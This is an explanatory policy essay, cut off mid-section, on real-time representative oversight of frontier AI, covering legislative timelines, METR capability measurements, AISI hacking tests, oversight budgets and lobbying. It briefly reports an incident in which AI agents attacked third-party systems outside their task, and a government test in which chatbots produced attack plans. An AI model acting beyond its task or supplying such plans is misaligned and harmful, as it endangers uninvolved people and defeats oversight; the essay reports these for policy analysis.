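# Real-time representative oversight of powerful AI: what it would require and why current institutions lag

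## What real-time representative oversight means, and the argument for it

Real-time representative oversight of artificial intelligence is public control over the most powerful AI systems that answers to the people those systems affect and works fast enough to change what a company does before harm becomes permanent. The term covers a range of proposals. Their proponents, who include political scientists, former officials and the head of an AI company, disagree about a great deal, but they all object that a few companies build very capable systems at great speed while legislatures, regulators and courts can take years to respond.

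This oversight would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the products that run on them. Each model is a large neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier companies. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle in which developers design, train, test, adjust, deploy and monitor a model, then use what they learn in the next round of training. The most important points in this cycle for oversight are the start of training, public release, and the less visible step of internal deployment, when a company uses a model itself before releasing it or without ever releasing it.

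### Who decides now

In the United States, the company decides at each of those moments. Allen and colleagues thought it "hardly controversial" to regret that a handful of Silicon Valley executives and investors controlled new technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have since passed transparency laws with his company's support. Such laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but a company can comply without asking anyone's permission. Federal testing remains voluntary, as the former White House technology official Karen Kornbluh points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026).

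Evaluators from outside the developing team, such as the research organisation METR, test some models and review some companies' safety claims. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, who would have lasting, employee-like access to the training process as well as to finished models, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge within hours. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, objects that the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply. Such evaluators can warn of risks, but the companies still make the decisions.

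One of Amodei's two reasons for acting in September was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, with less and less human work. He wrote that this had been driving much faster progress since roughly the summer of 2026, and that without checks it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. It also makes internal deployment more important, because a model that helps build its successor does so inside the company, where customers and voters cannot see it.

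### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a new kind of oversight has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions to train, internally deploy or release frontier AI can affect nearly everyone, including people who never use it.
2. The people who make these decisions answer mainly to investors and to other executives.
3. The decisions come faster than elections, legislation and court cases.
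4. Some of the decisions are irreversible.
5. People whom a decision affects ought to have a share in controlling it.
6. So oversight of frontier AI must become both faster and more representative.

The first four premises are factual, and evidence could overturn any of them. The fifth is moral. Someone who rejects it can still accept the part of the conclusion about speed, because irreversible harm is a reason for quick control by anyone competent, including a general or a panel of engineers. The claim that oversight should be more representative requires the moral premise.

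The first premise requires only that some decisions have very wide effects. Most new models change little for most people. One decision with wider effects was how OpenAI ran the AI agents in the incident that gave Amodei his other reason for acting in September. In that incident, which also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the targets were third parties with no say in how OpenAI ran its agents. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Mackenzie Austin, 2026) notes that frontier companies themselves warn of far worse, up to human extinction.

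On the second premise, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few companies in an outright race for market share and investors' cash. Amodei would object that this leaves out motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that good practice at one company leads others to follow. Even if all of that is true, it shows that executives can choose well, while the premise concerns whether anyone outside can make them. Tang raises a different doubt in World Summit AI's interview *Who controls AI?*, arguing that every consequential use of AI still needs some human institution to sign off, so power sits with whoever signs. That is a fair point about a hospital or a ministry that adopts a model, but it offers little reassurance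 about internal deployment, where the company signs off on its own use.

The measured delays of each institution matter more to the third premise than impressions do, but the rough scale is clear. By Amodei's account, AI models could barely write a sensible line of code in 2022, and by June 2026, about one American presidential term later, they were doing most of the programming at the big AI developers.

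The fourth premise holds for only some steps. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. Once copies of the model's files are public, nobody can recall them, and making more costs almost nothing. For that reason, Bremmer and Suleyman, a political scientist and an AI entrepreneur, expected in 2023 that released models would end up everywhere. Switching a system off may not reverse its effects either. In Kentucky, officials withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but the social workers did not regain the skills they had lost, and their work stayed automated. *Beyond Individual Accountability*, a 2024 political theory paper by Bogiatzis-Gibbons, uses the case to argue that holding a designer responsible afterwards may not be enough.

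The same paper supplies the moral premise that those who take part in an activity, use it or feel its effects ought to control it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons concedes that the principle has limits. It is hard to say whom a given AI system affects and by how much, and states are very unlikely to give votes to foreigners, although AI crosses borders. Collective decisions also take time and effort, so the public cannot rule on every algorithm. Libertarians raise the deeper objection that owners may do as they like with their property. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that absolute ownership suits AI systems poorly because many rest on joint work, public subsidy and other people's data. This reply counts against absolute ownership, but it does not show that being affected is always enough for a vote. A familiar counterexample suggests it is not, since a marriage affects the rejected suitor, who has no claim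 to a say in it. The premise is safest when limited to large effects that people did not choose and cannot easily escape, which are the effects the first and fourth premises describe. The record of citizens' assemblies bears on the separate question of whether lay people know enough to use such control well.

### What counts as real time

"Real time" suggests a fixed speed, something like live television. For oversight it makes more sense as a comparison between two lengths of time. The window for action runs from a warning sign to the step that nobody can undo. The response time runs from the same warning sign to an effective public action, and it has four stages. Oversight is real-time when

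observing + judging + deciding + acting < window for action.

Every number in this example is invented. A frontier company's new model breaks into a well-defended test network, and the company plans to publish the model's files 45 days later, which leaves a 45-day window. One country relies on written reports and a new decision by its legislature, while another has evaluators inside the company and a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that sets off a required action once met.

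| Stage (invented figures) | Reports and a new decision | Evaluators inside and a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | 20 days | 2 days |
| Judging | 30 days | 10 days |
| Deciding | 60 days | 1 day |
| Acting | 10 days | 3 days |
| Response time | 120 days | 16 days |

The first country acts 75 days too late. Even if it had all the information it needed immediately, its response would still take 100 days, so proposals for transparency alone fall short of real-time oversight, however useful they are. The second country acts with 29 days to spare, but it would also be too late if recursive self-improvement shrank the window to 12 days.

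A country can also lengthen the window. If the law made the company wait another 90 days before publishing, the window would grow to 135 days and even the slow response would arrive in time. Amodei's proposal to pace AI development partly takes this approach, since he argues that a slower advance would give society more time for "necessary public deliberations". The calculation also leaves out the errors that a faster response can cause. Judging in ten days instead of thirty may produce more false alarms, and a wrong order to stop can hurt people who would have benefited from the model.

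Oversight then has five parts: seeing, judging, deciding, acting and answering to the public. The last has no row in the table because most of it happens outside the emergency, so it doesn't require a referendum in 16 days. Citizens or their representatives can decide beforehand what should trigger action and who may order it. Afterwards, they can examine what the overseers did and replace them.

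### Fast without the public, and the public without speed

A government response can be fast or representative without being both, and American politics in 2026 offers an example of each. On September 29, seventeen days after Amodei's call to slow down, the heads of the largest AI companies went to lunch at the White House and signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. That is extremely quick for a government. The signatories called the agreement "morally binding". According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Austin adds that Trump had earlier threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory power if they tried to slow AI down, and that the morning after the signing, the head of the Federal Trade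 Commission, the consumer protection and antitrust agency, revealed an investigation of several signatories. No legislature voted on any of this. The accord was reached quickly, but it barely counts as oversight because no one outside the companies can enforce it.

The US Congress has the opposite problem. It is representative, since voters choose its members and can remove them, but it is slow. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported at the end of November that AI legislation had largely stalled, though that may change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Some of the slowness is useful. Amodei complains about it, but he also grants that governments have grave powers and that it is usually best if they do not use them hastily. A reform that just removed hearings and votes would reduce delay, but it would also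 remove protection against hasty use of those powers.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

Scholars of technology worried about this long before frontier AI. In 1980, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, society could easily change its course but does not yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, which makes it hard to change.

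Amodei's account of Anthropic's lobbying is a good example. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company suspected AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers, so the company backed disclosure laws. By June 2026 he thought the risks had clearly arrived, and he wanted testing to be mandatory and the government to have the power to block releases. His critics may reply that a company has an obvious interest in disclosure rules coming first and binding ones later. But the difficulty he describes is real, and it is a reason to avoid making rules too early as well as too late.

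The pacing problem is simply that law moves more slowly than technology. *Experts alone can't handle AI*, published in The Conversation, argues that AI raises hard choices faster than modern democracies can work through them together. The pacing problem often occurs alongside Collingridge's dilemma, but the two need different remedies. Continuous observation helps with the dilemma because legislators who could pass a law overnight would still need to know what to put in it. Powers prepared in advance help with the pacing problem, which would remain even for a legislature with perfect foresight if it took three years to vote. Proposals for real-time oversight therefore usually include both.

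Neither problem is inevitable, because the speed of AI development depends on what companies choose to do and what governments reward. Karpf makes this point against talk of inevitability. Whether law is too slow therefore depends partly on how fast companies decide to build.

### What the public's part would have to be

In an October 2026 essay, Austin writes that any governance arrangement that emerges must, at a minimum, be representative, transparent and accountable. Other writers help explain what these terms mean.

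- **Representative.** For the technology policy specialist Kris Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, the public defines the values and priorities, and experts work out how to carry them out. The public may speak through people it elects or through a sample that resembles it.
- **Transparent.** Bogiatzis-Gibbons, writing about governments' own use of AI, asks at least that citizens know which systems exist and what they can do.
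- **Accountable.** Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, stress the public's ability to contest decisions collectively. That is more than receiving an explanation of them.

Austin judges the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by much the same standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up this body to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents, and they say they modelled it on the American securities industry's self-regulator. Austin replies that the securities self-regulator works because a public commission oversees it, and that the new body has no such oversight. Austin also cites polls in which 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation and 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The polls show public support for control of AI but not agreement on who should exercise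 it, and Rose finds little consensus on that question.

Austin's three requirements do not include speed, although the essay warns that time is running out. An institution could meet all three and still act months too late. The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project treats speed as central. It defines collective intelligence as a society's ability to set shared priorities and act on them, through markets, parliaments, courts and any other means people may invent. The project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) argues that this ability must improve as fast as AI does, and sets a goal for it to begin "to keep pace with progress in artificial intelligence" by 2030. This is the closest the literature comes to demanding that societies put as much ambition into governing AI as companies put into building it. According to the roadmap, one reason this ambition is lacking is that better ways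 of deciding together are a public good, which everyone can enjoy and few have a reason to pay for. Allen and colleagues likewise call for large investments in "democracy itself".

In an earlier founding essay, the Collective Intelligence Project challenged the belief that a society must give up progress, safety or public participation to have the other two. Its example of sacrificing participation for safety was China's response to Covid, in which strict monitoring and control were followed by protests and an abrupt reversal. The group hopes that better institutions can deliver all three, but its research programme has not yet shown that they can.

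"Keeping pace" is also hard to check, because there is no common unit for measuring a society's collective intelligence against a model's abilities. The response-time comparison makes the idea testable. For each dangerous decision, public institutions have to finish observing, judging, deciding and acting before it is too late to intervene. They do not have to think as fast as AI or improve at the same rate.

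## How long current institutions take, stage by stage

Laws are dated, so their delays are easy to measure. The EU's AI Act has the longest record because it covers everything from recruitment software to frontier models and its last duties do not begin until 2028.

### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, finished agreeing on a text in June 2024. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act entered into force on August 1 of that year. Most of its duties took effect later.

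| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 9, 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text, with new rules for general-purpose models | 32 |
| June 13, 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the Act | 38 |
| August 1, 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2, 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 63 |
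| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin (postponed) | 79 |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products begin (postponed) | 87 |

Lawmakers had to rewrite part of the Act midway. The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and placed few or no duties on most others. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. It can write a poem, rank job applicants or repair a power company's software. ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal, made this problem obvious. Within a week of the release, the Council adopted a position that left the details for general-purpose AI to a later measure. In June 2023, Parliament adopted its own version, which placed duties directly on the developers of such models. France, Germany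 and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, and the negotiators did not reach agreement until December.

The compromise was a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this group.

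The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline. It delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by sixteen months. The new dates in the table come from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to ensure that companies have technical standards and guidelines before the duties apply.

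The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI strengthened parts of the AI Act, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating it as a broad pause. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives December 2, 2026 as the start of both bans, about four months after the Omnibus was published.

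The EU used the Omnibus to amend the Act within two years of its entry into force, and needed only eight months to do so. This counts against part of a common complaint, made in the think tank Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, that the Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. But the most consequential change gave companies more time, which is easier to agree on than a new restriction.

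### California and the US Congress

California moved much faster, with its bill SB 53 taking effect 359 days after it was introduced. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it on January 7, 2025, and added its main disclosure duties in July. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires the largest frontier companies to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

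Those 359 days leave out an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required safety precautions before training and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice, which shaped SB 53. Counting from the first bill, California took about 23 months. The state also required less than the EU did, and a duty to disclose can start with few technical standards in place.

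The US Congress has several frontier AI bills before it but has passed none in the more than three and a half years since May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. Congress moved faster on a narrower AI problem. The Take It Down Act, which makes online platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, became law in May 2025, eleven months after senators first introduced it. Members of Congress could agree quickly on a harm that voters already recognised.

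### How fast the technology moves

The most widely cited measure of AI's pace is METR's "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times as the task lengths. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

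METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used 228 tasks to estimate time horizons of 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (uncertainty range 107 to 161), and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this speed-up comes from the choice of tasks, because the older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

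The measurements are also running out of hard tasks. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks that METR rated at eight hours or more, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that results above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. For example, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful.

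A second measure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that builds simulated computer networks and tests whether a model can break into them unaided. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated small corporate network. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the task, which takes human professionals about 20 hours. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

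AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network that had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI reported that OpenAI's newest models had beaten it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

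The two results came about eight months apart. A bill that was introduced on the day the small network fell and moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in April 2027, four months after the hardest network fell.

### The doubling formula

A simple formula combines the two kinds of date. If a measured ability doubles every d months, it doubles L/d times while a rule takes L months to arrive. The rule then meets systems that are

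2^(L/d)

times further along on that measure. For L = 40 and d = 6 there are 6.7 doublings, and the result is about 100. These round numbers are close to real ones. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days is a little over six months.

The table below uses exact dates, and for each row it takes the doubling time that METR measured for the nearest matching period.

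| Interval | L in days | d in days | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 1,198 | 196 | about 70 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, agreement to enforcement | 967 | 131 | about 170 |
| California, SB 1047's introduction to SB 53's effect | 694 | 131 | about 40 |
| California, SB 53's introduction to its effect | 359 | 131 | about 7 |

When EU negotiators agreed on their rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, the latest GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes. Multiplying that by 170, the factor in the second row, gives about ten hours by August 2026, when the Commission could first impose fines under those rules.

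Because the doubling time is in an exponent, small errors in it change the result a lot. Across METR's own range of 107 to 161 days, the 170 could be anything from about 64 to 525, and the faster trend since 2024 would give nearly 1,900. The row also assumes that the trend METR measured up to January continued until August. The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers in them, because California's shorter process left its law far less out of date than Europe's whichever doubling time one uses.

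### Why 170 times the task length is not 170 times the danger

The multiple is inconsistent even as a measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. In the EU example, about three of the seven doublings fall within that 2-to-30-minute range.

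The human times are uncertain too. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor cancels out of the formula, but a 10% change in the doubling time would still move the 170 to somewhere between 105 and 295.

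METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have recorded in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap would not affect the formula, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that ability at real work doubles more slowly. The multiples in the table would then be too high for practical purposes. However, Naam's figures test extrapolations, not METR's measurements, and the growth he describes for OpenAI covers only June to October, so they cannot establish the true rate.

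Danger also depends on things outside the model, such as who can use it, which safeguards are on and how well the targets defend themselves. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test. Its blog post on the result says no defenders were active and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Defences can also improve. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

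Not all of these points make the danger smaller. On Zero Energy, one OpenAI model failed in every run and its successors succeeded in every run. A modest gain in ability can carry a model past the point where an attack starts to work, which raises the danger by far more than the multiple. Another model might double its time horizon by getting better at long accounting projects, without becoming more dangerous.

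The multiple measures how outdated a rule's assumptions may be. Outdated assumptions matter most for rules that name a particular test or amount of computing, and much less for a duty to report serious incidents, which means roughly the same thing whatever the model can do.

### Which stage takes longest

The same dates show how long each stage took. The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, so the period from then until the proposal can count as the judging stage. The deciding stage ran from the proposal to the Act's signature. The acting stage runs from the signature to the day an authority can enforce a duty or, for high-risk systems, the day the duty begins.

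| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | 14 months | 9 months of expert review, mostly alongside the bill |
| Deciding | 38 months | 9 months |
| Acting | 26 months for general-purpose models, 42 for stand-alone high-risk systems | 3 months |

Deciding took about half of the total time for general-purpose models, but for high-risk systems acting takes longer than deciding did because of the postponement. These shares also depend on the starting point, since a count from 2021 includes time before ChatGPT existed. Counted from ChatGPT's release, deciding took 18 months and acting another 26. Deciding twice as fast would therefore have saved only nine of those 44 months.

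Observing is quick by comparison when someone has access. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, mostly because of restarts and checks for cheating. It does not measure every model, and it publishes its estimates only once a model is public. In its May 2026 listing, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 still had no figure. Weeks of observing are a small part of a response that takes years, but if a company planned an irreversible step for next month, they could take up most of the time left before it.

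All of these delays come from making a new law. Once a law exists, a government can respond to a particular warning much sooner, as California's 15-day reporting deadline shows, though that deadline speeds up only the observing stage.

### When democracies have moved fast

The EU can pass laws much faster than such timelines suggest, which is evidence against the conclusion some people draw from them that democracy is simply too slow for AI. On March 17, 2021, five weeks before it proposed the AI Act, the Commission proposed a common Covid certificate so that people could travel between member states. Parliament and Council signed that law 89 days later, and it applied from July 1. The AI Act went through the same basic legislative procedure and took 1,149 days from proposal to signature.

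National legislatures have been faster still. In March 2020 the US Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2 trillion, eight days after Senate leaders introduced the text. In 2008 the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to rescue the financial system, and Congress approved the money within two weeks, even though the House of Representatives voted down the first version. Britain's Parliament took three days in February 2008 to give the government power to nationalise the failing bank Northern Rock, and six days in 2020 to pass its Coronavirus Act.

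Several conditions made this possible. The harm was already visible, so few legislators disputed that they had to act. Finance ministries, tax offices and central banks could start spending or lending almost at once, without years of standard-setting. Before Covid appeared, British officials had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic, which they then adapted. Many of the measures had expiry dates. The Covid certificate law was to last twelve months, so members could vote for it without permanently deciding how much health data travellers should have to show.

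To act quickly, legislators gave ministers very broad powers after little debate. The US Treasury soon used its rescue money to buy shares in banks instead of the bad loans it had told Congress it would buy. That flexibility probably helped, but it left Congress with little control over how the money was spent. A similar law for AI might give a president sweeping power over frontier companies with almost no representative oversight.

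Legislatures were also slow to start on the emergency laws. Depositors were queueing outside Northern Rock five months before Parliament voted, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency eight weeks before the CARES Act. Both legislatures decided quickly, but only once people were losing money or dying. A law passed after a dangerous model's files have been published cannot recall them, whereas relief payments still help unemployed workers even when they arrive late.

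## Why the gap persists: information, staff, money and law

The first warning signs from frontier AI usually appear inside the company training the model, unlike those of a bank run or a pandemic. Public bodies often learn of them late, with few people to examine them and weak powers to respond. Greater speed would help with some of these problems but do little about others.

### Companies know first

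A frontier company tests a model repeatedly during training, so its staff can know about a dangerous ability weeks or months before release. Federal testing is voluntary, so a company can decline a test or offer the model too late for the results to matter. The testers also need the company's goodwill to see its next model, which gives them a reason not to embarrass it over this one. Kornbluh adds that the new testing regime is secret. If the results stay secret, a worrying result cannot start a public debate about new law. Some secrecy makes sense because a full account of how a model attacks a power grid would help attackers, but that doesn't justify making the testing voluntary.

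Sometimes the company doesn't know either. Kornbluh quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Requiring disclosure doesn't help when nobody has the information. Getting it takes more testing, and outsiders can do some of that without permission. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that its investigators had posed as attackers and questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. But an investigation like this tests products already on sale, so it starts after release and misses internal deployment completely.

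Passing laws faster would not fix this unless one of them required access. Suppose the company in the earlier invented example, with its 45-day window, tells the government only on day 40. The well-prepared country still needs 14 days to judge, decide and act, so it finishes nine days late.

### Ten million dollars against two billion

Kornbluh puts the budget of the US testing centre at about $10 million a year and compares it with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on overseeing drugs. The statement accompanying the 2026 budget law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allows "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), written by two employees of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives $11 million. The Institute for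 Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. Depending on which figure is used, the FDA's drug programme has 140 to 210 times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the shortfall, because the FDA reviews thousands of applications and inspects factories around the world, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. Fees from drug companies also pay for most of the FDA's drug work. It is fairer to compare the centre's budget with its own assignments. The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do what the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it, and it has between 12% and 18% of that. The institute is arguing for a bigger budget and may have estimated generously, but the UK's AI Security Institute had about as much in 2025, with roughly £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Those resources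 help explain why a British body built the hardest public test of AI hacking.

The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but only one of its units specialised in the safety of the most capable models. It hired technology specialists on the EU's scale for contract staff, which starts at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances. The UK institute advertised most of its technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. According to Kornbluh, Anthropic's stock market listing left hundreds of its employees with more than $100 million each. Someone at the top of the UK range would need about 500 years to earn that much. The UK institute has still recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a government that needs dozens of such people cannot count on all of them accepting lower pay.

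Budgets also change slowly. FedScoop (2026) reported that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". The administration then asked Congress to raise the centre's funding to $28 million for the fiscal year starting that October, although the same request would cut NIST's overall budget by 28%, excluding projects added by members of Congress. At the end of November, Kornbluh still put the centre's budget at about $10 million. By June 2026, NIST's planners had moved on to the request for the fiscal year starting in October 2027. If they had found that month that they needed a new testing team, the regular budget might have paid for it 16 months later. By then, AI time horizons would have doubled more than three times at the 131-day doubling time that METR measured.

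Faster budgeting would shorten that wait. But speeding up decisions without adding staff could make oversight worse, because an agency with ten days to judge a model and too few testers would have to rely on the company's own test results.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024. Roughly half of that, around $18 million, was spent in the first nine months of 2026, which is more than the testing centre receives in a year on any of the estimates. Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

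Lobbying can work without bribery or threats. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI. Their aides have to understand these bills quickly, but Congress closed its own technology office in 1995. Company lobbyists have the time and knowledge to explain what a clause would do. Their explanation may be honest and still focus mostly on the costs to companies.

Election spending is more openly adversarial. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Before the November 2026 elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the election spending came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. *AI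 super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future as favouring light regulation and a national rulebook that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

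Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, but Democrats did well generally, so the AI money may have made little difference.

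These results make it hard to argue that AI companies bought the election, but the companies may still have frightened legislators. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the strategy to a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a large fund in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted regulation and reward those who didn't. A legislator who sees $8.1 million spent against the author of a safety law might quietly drop a similar bill. The evidence for this effect is thin because nobody can count the bills that members never introduced. The industry also appears to have retreated. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, which campaign finance observers blamed on public hostility to AI.

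Public First outspent its rival in the fight over Bores, so an advocate's claim to the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" is too strong. But Public First also depends on a frontier company. Voters heard two versions of AI policy from well-funded campaigns, and people with a stake in the rules paid for both.

Fear of China adds to the pressure. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump has rejected a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Faster procedures would not change his mind and might only let him reject proposals sooner.

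### What the Supreme Court changed

American regulation has traditionally stayed flexible because Congress writes a broad duty, such as taking "adequate precautions", and an agency decides what those words require as the technology changes. Two recent Supreme Court decisions have made this arrangement less dependable.
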